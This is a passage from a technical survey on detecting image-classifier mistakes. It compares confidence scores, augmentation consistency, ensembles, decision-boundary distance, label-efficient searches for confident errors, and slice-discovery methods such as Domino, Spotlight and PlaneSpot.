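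Region-based estimates also depend on future mistakes occurring in the same regions as past ones. Bonnier did not test EDIP under distribution shift and recommends retraining it on fresh data when necessary. The results for both EDIP and CANARY cover predictions at every confidence level, so they don't show whether either method can find the mistakes among equally confident predictions.

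## Detecting mistakes near the decision boundary

A small change, such as different lighting in a photograph or different random numbers in training, can change a prediction near the decision boundary. Several methods make such changes deliberately and treat a prediction as suspect if it differs afterward. They require extra computation, so they are useful only if they improve on the classifier's output, which already indicates how close the decision was.

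### Three scores from one output

Confidence, entropy and the margin all come from a single run of the network. Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the three scores always rank predictions in the same order. With three classes, they can produce three different orders:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence | Entropy | Margin |
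|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| B | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.95 | 1.10 |

From most to least suspect, confidence ranks the three cases B, A, C, entropy ranks them B, C, A, and the margin ranks them A, B, C. The margin puts A first because it depends only on the top two classes, cat and dog, which are nearly tied. Entropy is high for C because two other classes share the remaining probability. If the probabilities are accurate, the chances of error are 55% for B, 50% for A and 40% for C, so confidence gives the right order. Entropy or the margin can do better only where the probabilities are wrong.

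On real classifiers, the choice between confidence and entropy rarely matters much. Gogulapati considers the difference too small to interpret from a single training run.

### Six small changes to the image

Kalita and Singh designed their October 2026 study, cited earlier for its tests within margin bands, to find out when stability adds information to confidence. They make six copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brightened, one with more contrast, one blurred, one compressed as a JPEG and one with faint noise. Label stability $S$ is the share of the $K$ copies that keep the predicted class. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average change in confidence, from $c$ for the original to $c^{(k)}$ for copy $k$. The consistency score $C$ combines them:

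$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|c - c^{(k)}\big| \qquad\qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

The classifier labels the toy photograph "cat" at 70.5%. If five copies stay "cat", at 66%, 72%, 70%, 75% and 64%, and the compressed copy becomes "dog" at 52%, then $S$ is 5/6, $D$ is 0.06 and the consistency score is 0.89.

The formula for $D$ can miss a change in the predicted label, because a copy that switches from "cat" at 70.5% to "dog" at 70.5% counts as having no change in confidence. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions, but none brought the consistency score within 0.04 of plain confidence.

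For the main test, they froze four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs of objects), Intel-Scene (photographs of places) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). That gave 16 configurations and, with three random seeds each, 48 runs. Consistency did worse than plain confidence in all 16 configurations. The table shows the mean AUROC for detecting mistakes for these networks and three other groups of networks.

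| Networks | Runs | Plain confidence | Consistency score | Confidence averaged over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | – |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | – |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| 13 varied networks with a new last layer for CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.865 |

The consistency score needs seven runs of the network per image and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as confidence. Stronger changes to the image made the score worse at detecting mistakes. On the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five levels of change to 0.755 at the strongest.

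Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. A network that confidently mistakes a fox for a dog will usually make the same mistake on a slightly blurred copy.

### A flip requires a small margin

Kalita and Singh also prove an inequality that helps explain these results. Let $\gamma$ be the margin of the original prediction $\hat{c}$, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when the image changes. A rival class $j$ can overtake $\hat{c}$ only if the change closes the margin, so a flip requires

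$$\gamma \;\le\; |\Delta_{\hat{c}}| + |\Delta_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The toy photograph has a margin of 1. If blurring lowers the cat logit by 0.3 and raises the dog logit by 0.4, the length of $\Delta$ is 0.5. The prediction cannot flip, because √2 × 0.5 is about 0.71, which is less than the margin.

The margin is already in the original output, so stability can add information only through how the logits move. The tests within margin bands showed that, on ordinary images, this movement barely differs between correct and wrong predictions.

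The inequality also makes it possible to certify a prediction as stable without altering the image. Kalita and Singh altered 1,000 unlabelled images, recorded the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for each, and set a threshold that about 5% of these values exceeded. They certified new predictions whose margin was above the threshold. For a new image from the same source, the chance that the prediction is certified but still flips is at most 5%.

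Over 84 runs, the method certified 23% of images. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. About one certified prediction in 90 was therefore wrong, and none of the six changes was likely to expose the mistake.

### Inflated confidence and stable mistakes

Correct and wrong predictions respond differently to changes in the input when something has inflated the classifier's confidence. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, a score based on blur alone detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

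Deliberate attacks also inflate confidence. Under a weak attack, the consistency score separated attacked images from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence achieved only 0.37, worse than guessing. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade the consistency score, but such attacks changed only 6–9% of the predictions.

Mistakes can also be stable without any noise or attack. The frozen networks classified only 57–66% of the retinal scans correctly, yet 91–94% of the altered copies kept their predicted class. Part of the cause was the mix of classes, since scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of these scans.

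Kalita and Singh reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its prediction stayed the same for 82% of their altered copies. For the retinal scans, adjusting the logits to the true class shares raised the average recognition rate for drusen across all the networks from 14% to 53%. That correction requires only the share of each class in the new data, not information about individual mistakes.

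### Averaging the copies

Averaging the confidence over copies works better than counting flips. The 0.939 in the table, the exception mentioned earlier, comes from averaging over mirror images and two-pixel shifts instead of the six changes above. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement between copies only adds a noisier measurement of the same thing.

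The gain did not appear in the 13 varied networks, where averaged confidence tied with plain confidence and label agreement between the copies reached only 0.742. The three seeds in the CIFAR-10 test changed only the image sample and the random noise, because the test used networks that others had already trained.

Averaging is riskier when it also decides the predicted class. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found that it can raise overall accuracy while turning many correct predictions into wrong ones. If every augmented copy of a fox image gets about 99% for "dog", the average is also about 99%, so this score also fails to detect stable, confident mistakes.

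### Disagreement among networks

A deep ensemble tests whether a prediction survives retraining. Its cost grows with the number of networks $M$, since each has to be trained and then run on every input. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D_{\text{JS}}$$

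The sum is the networks' average entropy, and $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures their disagreement. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 90% and 10% in a two-class task. The entropy of the average is 0.693, of which 0.325 is the networks' average entropy and 0.368 is disagreement. If both give 50%, the entropy is again 0.693 but the disagreement is zero. A score based on disagreement alone would therefore rank a completely ambiguous photograph as no more likely to be misclassified than one that both networks recognise with certainty.

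In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) compared two scores for finding errors in simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members: the disagreement among members and the entropy of their average prediction. When they reviewed the 10% of cases that each score ranked as most suspect, they caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors with disagreement than with entropy.

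Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve the problem. In their model, some cases come from a shifted regime in which the members' scores scatter more widely. A larger ensemble can identify that regime more reliably, but averaging more scores also cancels more of the scatter, so the regime has less effect on whether the ensemble is wrong. With three times as much scatter in the shifted regime, their theorem limits that effect to 22 percentage points for three members and 1.3 points for 50. The theorem assumes that the scatter is independent between members, and they tested no trained networks.

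Disagreement between different types of model can be very informative. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026), a random forest, boosted trees and logistic regression classified machine faults under operating conditions missing from their training data. When one model disagreed with the other two, those two were wrong 72.9% of the time. When all three agreed, they were still wrong in about 475 cases, or 28.7% of the time.

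Evidence on ensembles of similar networks is mixed. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline brain tumours, a single network's confidence detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.87, and an ensemble of three improved this by only 0.004–0.009. *RADMI* (2026), also about segmentation, reports a larger advantage. Ensemble uncertainty had a correlation of 0.715 with wrongly labelled pixels, against 0.493 for softmax entropy. The size of the difference between these studies is hard to judge because correlation and AUROC are not directly comparable.

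Training several last layers on one frozen representation takes much less compute, but it helps little. Kalita and Singh combined five such layers and raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.851 to 0.854.

Separately trained networks tend to share their confident mistakes. Inoue's two GoogLeNets, for example, had 43 mistakes in common. Averaging left the error rate at 29.6% even among predictions 50–60% of the way down the confidence ranking. When Inoue added GoogLeNet to the weaker AlexNet, AlexNet's most confident fifth of predictions also hardly improved. Inoue's explanation is that averaging cannot produce a decision boundary that all the networks have missed.

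### Estimating the distance to the boundary

An attack can search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, instead of trying a few fixed changes. DeepFool, a common method, approximates the class scores as linear around the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The size of the total change is an upper limit on the image's true distance from the decision boundary. Each step requires new gradients, so the search takes far more computation than a single run of the network.

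Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate how far images were from the decision boundary in small networks that classified digits and clothing. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, although the networks usually assigned high confidence to both. This suggests that distance could provide information that confidence does not, but the paper, marked as work in progress, does not compare images with equal confidence.

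*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used another attack to sort test images into ten equal groups by their distance from the decision boundary. Accuracy and confidence rose with distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Overconfidence was generally worst near the boundary, though the closest ImageNet group was fairly well calibrated. Predicted probabilities varied most across five training runs for images near the boundary, so distance and ensemble disagreement partly measure the same thing.

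In some networks, the logit margin can substitute for pixel distance and takes much less computation. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that the margin can perfectly separate images whose predictions an attacker could flip from those whose predictions they could not, at every attack size, if and only if it ranks images in the same order as pixel distance. For the two networks where the rankings agreed only weakly, they trained a model on the representation to estimate the distance. Both methods detect fragile predictions, many of which are correct.

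Another score, fDBD, uses distances in representation space and needs only one run of the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives its formula. With $d_{\hat{c}k}$ for the distance to the boundary between the predicted class $\hat{c}$ and a rival $k$, $\mu$ for the average training representation and $K$ now for the number of classes,

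$$\text{fDBD}(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq \hat{c}} \frac{d_{\hat{c}k}}{\lVert h-\mu \rVert}$$

The toy photograph's distances to the boundaries, 0.71 and 0.47, average 0.59, and its distance from $\mu$ at (0, 0) is 2.24, so its score is 0.59/2.24, or 0.26. A photograph at (20, 10) has the same score, although its confidence is above 99.9%. The score can therefore flag some predictions whose confidence is high only because the activations are large. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts the score to language models by treating each possible next token as a class, and finds smaller distances for responses that contain hallucinations.

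Even the exact distance to the boundary would not fully determine how stable a prediction is. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that the boundary's shape also matters, because an input may be close to it in only a few directions. In tests by Kalita and Singh, JPEG compression changed CIFAR-10 images about half as much as brightening did, but it flipped 22% of predictions, compared with 3% for brightening.

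A large distance from the decision boundary does not rule out a confident mistake, because the representation of a fox image may lie deep among those of dogs, far from every boundary. To look for such mistakes, Bennette and colleagues compare an image's distance with the usual distance for images classified with the same confidence.

### A borderline input is not necessarily a mistake

Borderline inputs are easy to find because they are defined by their small margin, but it is much harder to predict which of them the classifier gets wrong. A detector can have a high overall AUROC and still be poor at predicting these mistakes.

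Suppose a two-class classifier makes 9,000 clear predictions, 1% of them wrong, and 1,000 borderline ones at 55% confidence, 45% of them wrong. A score that only separates the two groups detects mistakes with an AUROC of 0.89, but it ranks the 450 borderline mistakes the same as the 550 correct borderline predictions.

Whether anyone can do better depends on why the confidence is 55%. If each input really has a 55% chance of belonging to the predicted class, even an ideal classifier is wrong 45% of the time on this group. This unavoidable error is the Bayes noise in the decomposition by Rabanser and Papernot, and no error predictor can tell which predictions will be wrong.

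But half the predictions in the group might have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 20%. If a signal, perhaps the labels of neighbouring examples, could separate the halves, switching the answers in the unreliable half would raise accuracy on the group from 55% to 85%.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) separates mistakes caused by difficult inputs from mistakes caused by defects in the classifier. The task was to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, so geometry determines the correct label. Of the misclassified drawings, 53% lay very close to the *true* boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. The other 47% of misclassified drawings were not especially close, so the classifier's own boundary was probably in the wrong place. Even the difficult drawings had a definite answer that a better classifier might find.

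### Abstaining, relabelling or improving the classifier

If the classifier in the example abstains on all 1,000 borderline inputs, the error rate among accepted predictions drops from 5.4% to 1%, but someone must then review 550 correct predictions along with the 450 mistakes. If the reviewer always finds the right answer and a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. But a reviewer who has only the same ambiguous photograph may do no better than the classifier, so a second photograph or a medical test could help more.

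Rabanser and Papernot recommend labeling examples several times where the labels are noisy. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 20% of the time on a two-class task, the majority of five is wrong 6% of the time. Cleaner labels can improve both training and testing, and extra examples near the boundary can help locate it. More labels cannot add information missing from the image, although they can show that people disagree about it.

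A better classifier helps when the input contains useful information that the current classifier does not use. Rabanser and Papernot showed this on the two-moons data, where the points form two interlocking crescents. A more flexible model followed the boundary better than a straight line did and came closer to the ideal ranking. When they added noise so that the crescents overlapped, accuracy at a given coverage fell. For real classifiers, they suggest using a larger network or training a network to imitate a stronger one.

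Asking several people to label a sample of the borderline inputs can help decide which remedy to try. If they agree, a better classifier could probably learn the distinction. If they split about 55 to 45, a better classifier is unlikely to help much. The exception is when the true label comes from another source, such as a biopsy, and the image contains signs of it that people miss.

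## Finding confident mistakes by choosing what to label

A reviewer can look for borderline mistakes among the predictions with small margins. When every prediction under review is confident, the classifier's score gives much less guidance, and checking them all is usually too expensive. Instead, a person can label a limited number of confident predictions chosen by a program, which uses each label to guide its next choice. This search only has to find mistakes that show where the classifier is weak, whereas an error predictor has to score every prediction. A hospital could run such a search before it starts using a classifier it has bought.

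### A bandit for confident mistakes

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first algorithm for finding confident mistakes by choosing what to label. In its example, a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in training, so the classifier confidently labels a white dog "cat". The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights or training data. It searches the predictions of one class, here "cat", that have a confidence above 0.65. Each mistake it finds earns one point, minus a penalty for the labelling work, which can depend on the length of a text.

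The algorithm first divides the predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A simple rule defines each candidate group, such as that the sentence contains one word but not another. Each candidate has a penalty, which is lower if its members are close to one another and far from other groups, and if its rule is short. The algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining predictions relative to its penalty, until every prediction belongs to a group.

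Choosing which group to sample from is a multi-armed bandit problem, a name that comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm labels one prediction from each group and from then on always picks the group with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average payoff of group $i$ so far, $N_i$ the number of labels spent on it and $N$ the total number of labels. The second term is large for groups with few labels, so the search doesn't give up on a group too early.

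Suppose group A has produced four mistakes in ten labels and group B none in two, and labelling is free. A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next label goes to B. If three more labels in B find no mistakes, its score falls to 1.04, A's rises to 1.14, and the search returns to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also correct for groups shrinking as their predictions are labelled. A result obtained when a group had 100 unlabelled predictions counts half as much once only 50 remain.

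The method assumes that confident mistakes cluster in certain parts of the feature space and that the available features distinguish those parts from the rest. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the groups, the bandit does no better than picking groups at random.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with built-in weaknesses. They removed subgroups from two sets of sentences about films, trained a review classifier on electronics and tested it on books, and trained an image classifier on black dogs and non-black cats. The search could label a fifth of the confident predictions. Mistakes clustered in the groups, with the entropy of their distribution over groups 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. The complete method scored higher than random sampling, labelling the least confident predictions first, and labelling the inputs least similar to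 the training data. On the photographs, it used many labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and few on white cats, which the training data included.

These tests used words and image patches as features, so they do not show that a classifier's internal activations help find confident mistakes.

### Near-duplicates

Bansal and Weld object that a search can earn points by repeatedly finding nearly the same mistake. In their test on photographs of cats and dogs, the first five mistakes the best bandit policy found mostly involved tabby cats near a cage. The points also don't depend on whether a mistake is a rare oddity or lies in a crowded region, where many future inputs will fall.

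Their replacement scores how well the set $S$ of mistakes found so far covers the confident predictions. With $c_x$ for the confidence of prediction $x$,

$$U(S) = \sum_x c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

where the similarity is 1 for identical inputs and shrinks towards zero with distance. Suppose ten predictions at 90% confidence include six nearly identical tabbies and four nearly identical black cats, and the two kinds have a similarity of zero. Finding one misclassified tabby adds 5.4 to the score, a second tabby adds nothing, and a black cat adds 3.6. The bandit's scoring would give one point each time.

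The search then picks the prediction with the highest expected gain, which is its estimated chance of being wrong multiplied by the coverage it would add. The search first estimates this chance from the classifier's confidence, then adjusts it based on the share of mistakes found in the same cluster. On four datasets modelled on those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, this search scored 24–46% higher than the bandit and reached 48–74% of the score of a greedy search that knew all the mistakes in advance. The comparison with the bandit favours the coverage search because the bandit was not designed to maximise this score.

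Near-duplicates may also be less of a problem than the example suggests. Bennette and colleagues later measured how widely several searches spread their labels over the data and found little difference between the bandit, the coverage search and random sampling.

### Ten mistakes by chance

Maurer and Bennette, in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raise a more basic objection, the one described earlier in connection with calibration. If a calibrated classifier has 95% confidence in 200 predictions, a person who labels them should expect to find about 10 mistakes without any search method. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of mistakes found by the number that the confidence implies:

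$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{mistakes found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of labelled predictions, and SDR stands for standardised discovery ratio. The table gives the SDR for three imaginary searches of a calibrated classifier. The last search uses the earlier example of 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, in which one region of 100 predictions contains 40 of the 50 mistakes.

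| How 200 labels are spent | Confidence | Mistakes expected | Mistakes found | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random among 95% predictions | 95% | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| On the least confident predictions | 70% | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| On the whole region, then at random outside it | 95% | 10 | 41 | 4.1 |

The second search would rank first by number of mistakes found, even though it found only as many as the classifier's confidence predicted. Small differences in the ratio mean little, because random sampling at 95% would usually find between 4 and 16 mistakes.

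A search should also beat random sampling on the same classifier, because the classifier's overconfidence alone can push the ratio above 1. For example, if the classifier is right only 85% of the time when its confidence is 95%, random sampling finds about 30 mistakes and gets a ratio of 3.

Maurer and Bennette found that the coverage search did worse than labelling the least confident predictions first, even by its own coverage score, on all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. The two studies used different samples and, for the photographs, different networks, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Maurer and Bennette point to a flaw in the score that would explain their result. Finding mistakes near confident predictions raises the score, even when the mistakes themselves have low confidence.

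Their alternative gives a reward of $\ln(1/(1-c))$ for a mistake at confidence $c$, which is 3.0 at 95% and 1.2 at 70%. It subtracts the average distance from all predictions to the nearest mistake found, which favors spreading the search out. As it collects labels, the search trains an error predictor on them, a logistic regression that estimates each prediction's chance of being wrong from its confidence and the input's features.

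All the searches had similar ratios on the two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold. The new search usually had the best ratio on the book reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence extended to higher confidence levels. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times the coverage search's and 1.6 times the bandit's.

### Images that flip too easily

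The adversarial-distance search by Bennette and colleagues needs no labels to choose which images to check. It builds on the observation that two images with the same confidence can need different amounts of change to flip the predicted class. This may be because the classifier sometimes relies on fragile features that have little to do with the object.

The search uses the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class. It starts with a heavily altered copy of the image, which the classifier puts in another class. It then moves the copy towards the original in small random steps, keeping it on the other side of the decision boundary. The average pixel difference between the final copy and the original measures how hard the prediction was to flip.

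Less confident predictions generally flip more easily, so this number partly repeats the confidence. Bennette and colleagues remove the overlap by fitting a smooth curve $F$ that gives the usual change at each confidence level $c$. For an image $x$ and its altered copy $x'$, the adversarial distance is

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \lvert x - x' \rvert_{\text{mean}} - F(c)$$

If changing an image's pixels by an average of 2 units flips a prediction made with 95% confidence, and predictions at that confidence usually take 5 units to flip, the image's adversarial distance is 2 − 5 = −3. The person labels the images with the lowest adversarial distances first.

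The tests used three image classifiers with different weaknesses. One was trained on photographs of cats and dogs that included no black cats. Another learned to classify faces as male or female from colour photographs but was tested on greyscale ones, and a third had overfitted its training photographs of footwear. Bennette and colleagues first corrected each classifier with temperature scaling on validation data, to reduce the chance that the search would merely expose poor calibration. They ran each search on 1,000 random samples of 2,000 images, labelling 50 predictions with confidence above 0.65 each time.

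The adversarial-distance search had the highest discovery ratio on all three datasets. On the cats and dogs, where the classifier was only slightly overconfident, the search's first 20 labels revealed about four times as many mistakes as the classifier's confidence implied, and the ratio was still above 2 after 50 labels. The ratios for the other searches, including the bandit and the coverage search, stayed close to 1. On the faces, those searches also found nearly twice the expected number of mistakes, because the switch to grey photographs had made the classifier badly overconfident.

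Labelling the least confident predictions first found more mistakes in total, but only about as many as expected. Random sampling labelled predictions of similar confidence to those chosen by the adversarial distance and found fewer mistakes, so the advantage of the adversarial distance doesn't come from choosing less confident predictions. The first mistakes the adversarial distance found among the cats and dogs were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the missing black cats.

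*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to text and tables. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence, used that network's gradients to choose the direction of each change, and kept changing the input until the original classifier switched class. With 50 labels, the discovery ratio was close to 1 on film sentences, where the classifier showed little or no overconfidence, and near 2 on a set of speech sounds. Maurer and Bennette's search eventually reached the same ratio on the speech sounds, but it had to find its first mistake before its regression could learn anything. The 2021 paper suggests using the adversarial distance to find the first few mistakes, then switching to a trained error predictor.

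These distances are measured between pixels or input features, so they are evidence that information other than the classifier's confidence can reveal confident mistakes, but not that its internal representation can. In most tests, the advantage also shrank as the search used up the most suspicious inputs.

### How Domino finds groups of mistakes

Listing a classifier's mistakes on a labelled validation set is easy, but seeing what they have in common is harder. Several methods look for groups of similar inputs, often called slices, on which the classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works in three steps.

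The first step is to embed every validation image with a network other than the classifier under test. For ordinary photographs, this network is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings.

The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden groups. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its true class and $\hat{y}_i$ its predicted class. The fit maximises

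$$\sum_i \ln \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the share of examples in group $j$. The embeddings in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, and each group has its own proportions of true and predicted classes. An ordinary mixture model would group images only by appearance. The last two factors make this one "error-aware", because they favour groups whose members share the same kind of mistake. A larger $\gamma$ gives the classes more weight relative to appearance.

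Domino fits 25 groups and returns those with the largest gap between the true and predicted class proportions, summed over the classes. A group that is 80% foxes and 20% dogs, but that the classifier predicts to be 10% foxes and 90% dogs, has a gap of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If a group contained equal numbers of foxes mistaken for dogs and dogs mistaken for foxes, its gap would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. The method therefore depends on the mixture model to separate these two kinds of mistake.

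The third step describes each group in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what is unusual about the group. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose CLIP embedding best matches this difference. Stanford AI Lab's blog post on the method, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, gives the example of a standard image network that often fails to recognise cars. Two of the groups Domino found were photographs taken inside cars and photographs of racing cars.

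### Which embedding finds the groups?

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers, each trained to do badly on a known group of photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Some of the groups were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. Others were exceptions to a correlation that the classifier had learned, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without the chest drain that usually accompanies them. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of group.

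Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the mixture model and changed only the embedding. They took the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered group and measured the share that belonged to the true group. On photographs, the classifier's own final-layer activations scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP. BiT, a large network trained only on images, did as well as CLIP, so the advantage came from using another network rather than from CLIP's training on text.

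The gap was much smaller for groups that broke a learned correlation. A classifier that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains, but it doesn't have to represent what distinguishes a rare subtype. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that networks trained on broad categories represent different subtypes similarly.

### Spotlight and a successor

An earlier method does use the classifier's own final hidden layer. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search it for a compact region with a high average loss. A spotlight with centre $\mu$ and width controlled by $\tau$ gives example $i$, with representation $h_i$, the weight

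$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0\big)$$

The search moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum, typically 2% of the examples for images. Without that minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst example. To find more regions, the method reduces the losses of the examples already covered and repeats the search. In a two-class problem, the usual loss is 4.6 for a mistake at 99% confidence and 0.8 for one at 55%, so the method favours confident mistakes.

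On a network that classified faces by gender, one spotlight covered faces in profile, and others covered young children and black faces in poor light. On product reviews, one spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English consistently marked as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. Scattered labelling errors are less likely to dominate a spotlight, because it covers a whole region.

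Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, a paper from 2026, look for mistakes that are close neighbours of one another. They connect each validation example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. They then choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of closeness. The total weight cannot exceed a chosen share of the dataset. The first sum favours examples with a high loss, and the second favours examples that are connected to one another.

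The method, MCSD, did best on 886 classifiers from the public version of the Domino benchmark. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in the discovered group that belonged to the true group.

| Method | Broken correlation | Rare group | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

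In a test on driving scenes, the groups MCSD found for pedestrians and for traffic lights both consisted of photographs taken at night. MCSD also works for tasks other than classification because it needs only the loss.

### When all the blind spots are known

When a benchmark has one known weak group, researchers can't tell whether the other groups a method reports are false alarms or real weaknesses that nobody planted. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built SpotCheck to solve this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. SpotCheck generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a network to detect squares. It gives the wrong label to every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The network learns these wrong answers almost perfectly and makes hardly any other mistakes,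 so researchers know all of its blind spots.

A blind spot counts as found if the groups that lie at least 80% inside it together cover at least 80% of it. A group that lies mostly outside every blind spot is a false discovery. The comparison included Barlow, which fits a decision tree to the representation of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's penultimate representation to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and looks for clusters. The last column of the table shows results on real photographs from the COCO dataset, for which both 80% thresholds were lowered to 50%.

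| Method | Blind spots found, SpotCheck | False discoveries, SpotCheck | Blind spots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the planted blind spots in real photographs. False discoveries could not be counted there, because those networks may have had weaknesses besides the planted ones. The methods generally found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had several, partly because they merged different ones into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras".

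PlaneSpot came first here but last in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. A likely reason is how SpotCheck creates blind spots. A network that learns to give wrong answers for pictures with both a square and a circle has to represent that combination, so its activations make the blind spot easy to find. A network that has rarely seen a subtype doesn't have to represent it, and PlaneSpot's worst result was on rare groups. How well the classifier's own representation works for finding mistakes therefore depends on why they occur. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that natural blind spots may differ from planted ones.

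They also warn that a group selected for its mistakes can look worse than it is. If a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a method could return only the other 10%, making it seem that the classifier fails on all such photographs. To check, someone has to describe the group, collect new examples that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

### Mistakes outside every group

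Grouping methods can miss scattered mistakes because they concentrate labelling on certain groups. Han, Dong and Demartini make this objection to the bandit and the coverage search in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, and argue for examining every confident prediction instead.

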